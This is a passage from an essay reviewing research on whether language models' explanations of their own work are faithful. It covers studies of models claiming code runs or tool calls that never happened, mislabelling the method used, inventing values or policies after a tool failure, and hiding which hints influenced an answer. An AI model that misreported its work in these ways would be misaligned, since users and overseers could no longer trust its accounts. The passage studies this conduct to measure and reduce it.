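Newer studies let researchers see what the models did. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 436 problems about the atmosphere. They had the models answer with programs, which the researchers ran, and compared the results with answers the models wrote directly. They confirmed ten cases in which a model completely invented a run. Eight came from ClimateGPT models, which are specialised for climate questions, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B.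 They found none from the leading models, but they searched only for telltale wording in the responses.

Leading models did misreport which method they had used. One problem required Turner's coefficients for the spread of a smoke plume. GPT-5.5 claimed to have used them but used Briggs's instead. The program did run, and the only error in the solution was the label, which didn't match the code next to it. A crossword explanation that names the wrong word as the source of an anagram is as easy to check, but the claim "I rearranged the letters" can't be checked this way because it comes with no code.

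A claim to have used a tool can also be false because of how the surrounding software works. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied 13 mostly older models that could look up weather, appointments and similar information. In 0 to 42.5 percent of records, depending on the model, the model reported a result although no tool had run. If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text, the software took the answer and ended the task without carrying out the request.

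The false reports are real, but their rate depends partly on the software. A program that stopped the model after each request and supplied the tool's output would presumably have prevented many of them. Similarly, a letter test that makes a model answer with a single number prevents it from spelling the word out. The rate at which it falsely claims to have done so may not apply when it has room to write.

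Small differences in what a tool returns can also affect how honestly a model responds. Sethi and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made a tool return unusable data on 1,024 tasks. Under a typical prompt for a deployed product, 14.10 percent of the responses were dishonest, usually because the model asserted a value the data couldn't support or invented a policy as a reason to decline. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but reached 45.3 percent when it reported success and returned a missing, outdated or corrupted value. A word that arrives as a single token is a little like the second case, since nothing in the input marks the letters as missing. This is only an analogy, but it suggests a simple experiment in which the model is told that it can't see individual letters, to check whether it still claims to have counted them.

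### Training models to name the cause

If unfaithful explanations come from imitating how people write, different training might reduce them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this in July 2026 with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They added either a random word to a question, as in "Jordan *secretly* stayed late at the office", or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They then rewarded the model for mentioning the addition if it had changed the answer, and for not mentioning it if it hadn't.

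They measure the correlation between whether an addition mattered and whether the model mentions it. The correlation is 1 if the model mentions the addition in every case where it mattered and in no others, and 0 if its mentions are unrelated to influence. Suppose an addition mattered in 100 cases and not in another 100, and the model mentions it in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. The correlation is then (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / 10,000 = 0.6.

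After training on random words, Llama scored 0.536 and Qwen 0.404 on new questions of the same kinds. If the models were equally accurate in both groups, they decided correctly about 77 and 70 percent of the time, respectively. For opinions, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It reports the same two figures for models trained only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the addition had mattered, so one pair may be a copying error.

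Models that had learned to answer "yes" or "no" still didn't mention the additions when they explained their answers. So a model that can report a cause when asked directly may not volunteer it. Someone testing anagram explanations might likewise get different results from asking "How did you get that?" and "Did you use the letters?"

The effect of training on explanations carried over to two unfamiliar sets of questions, with scores of up to 0.691, but much less to another kind of addition. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions, or about 59 percent correct on the same assumption. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on opinions didn't carry over to random words for either model. Some of the improvement may also come from a flaw the researchers point out. Before training, they recorded which additions mattered, and they didn't update the record as the models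 changed.

Other methods may transfer better. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research in which training a model to resist one kind of bias also helped with eight others. But a model that resists a hint has less to disclose, and this training doesn't necessarily teach it to disclose the hints it does follow.

None of these experiments tested whether a model stops inventing steps. The reward in Cheah and colleagues' experiment depends only on whether the explanation mentions the added word when it should. A model could earn the full reward while falsely claiming to have checked every letter. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, which might leave less room for invented steps, but nobody counted the invented steps.

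### How far each result carries over

Rates measured on one model are a poor guide to rates on another. Across models, contradictory answers ranged from 0.04 to 13.49 percent of pairs, and acknowledged hints from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Even a model's successor can behave differently. The advantage of reasoning models is more consistent. It appeared for hints, contradictions and invalid steps in mathematics, and with models from several developers. I expect it to hold for claims about letters too, because these models can write the letters out.

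A model's rate on one task can't safely be assumed to hold on another either. In Young's study, rates varied widely with the kind of hint, and a single status message raised the rate of invented tool results from zero to nearly half. A model that falsely claims to have counted letters may be quite reliable about which symptoms affected its diagnosis, and the reverse is just as possible.

There is little evidence on other languages and scripts, because nearly all of these studies used English. Researchers would have to rework the argument from tokens for each script. Korean, for instance, groups its letters into syllable blocks, so 한 is one character made of three letters. The usual computer encoding stores it as three bytes, but these don't correspond to the three letters. Separating the characters, or even the bytes, would therefore not give the model the individual letters, whereas separating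 characters in English does. Chinese characters have no letters, though researchers could ask about their strokes or components. Hint studies would be easier to translate, but their rates might change if a model reasons in English about a question in another language.

The letter results carry over best to other claims of a definite action, such as running code, opening a file or checking every case in a proof, because someone can establish that the action didn't happen without knowing what did. They carry over poorly to explanations that cite reasons, such as those for a diagnosis or a moral choice. "I considered her age" describes no action that a log or a tokenizer could rule out, but changing the patient's age would test it. If the diagnosis never changes, the explanation is doubtful for much the same reason as when a model still answers "BERT" for an anagram of "John": the answer doesn't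 seem to depend on what the explanation cites.
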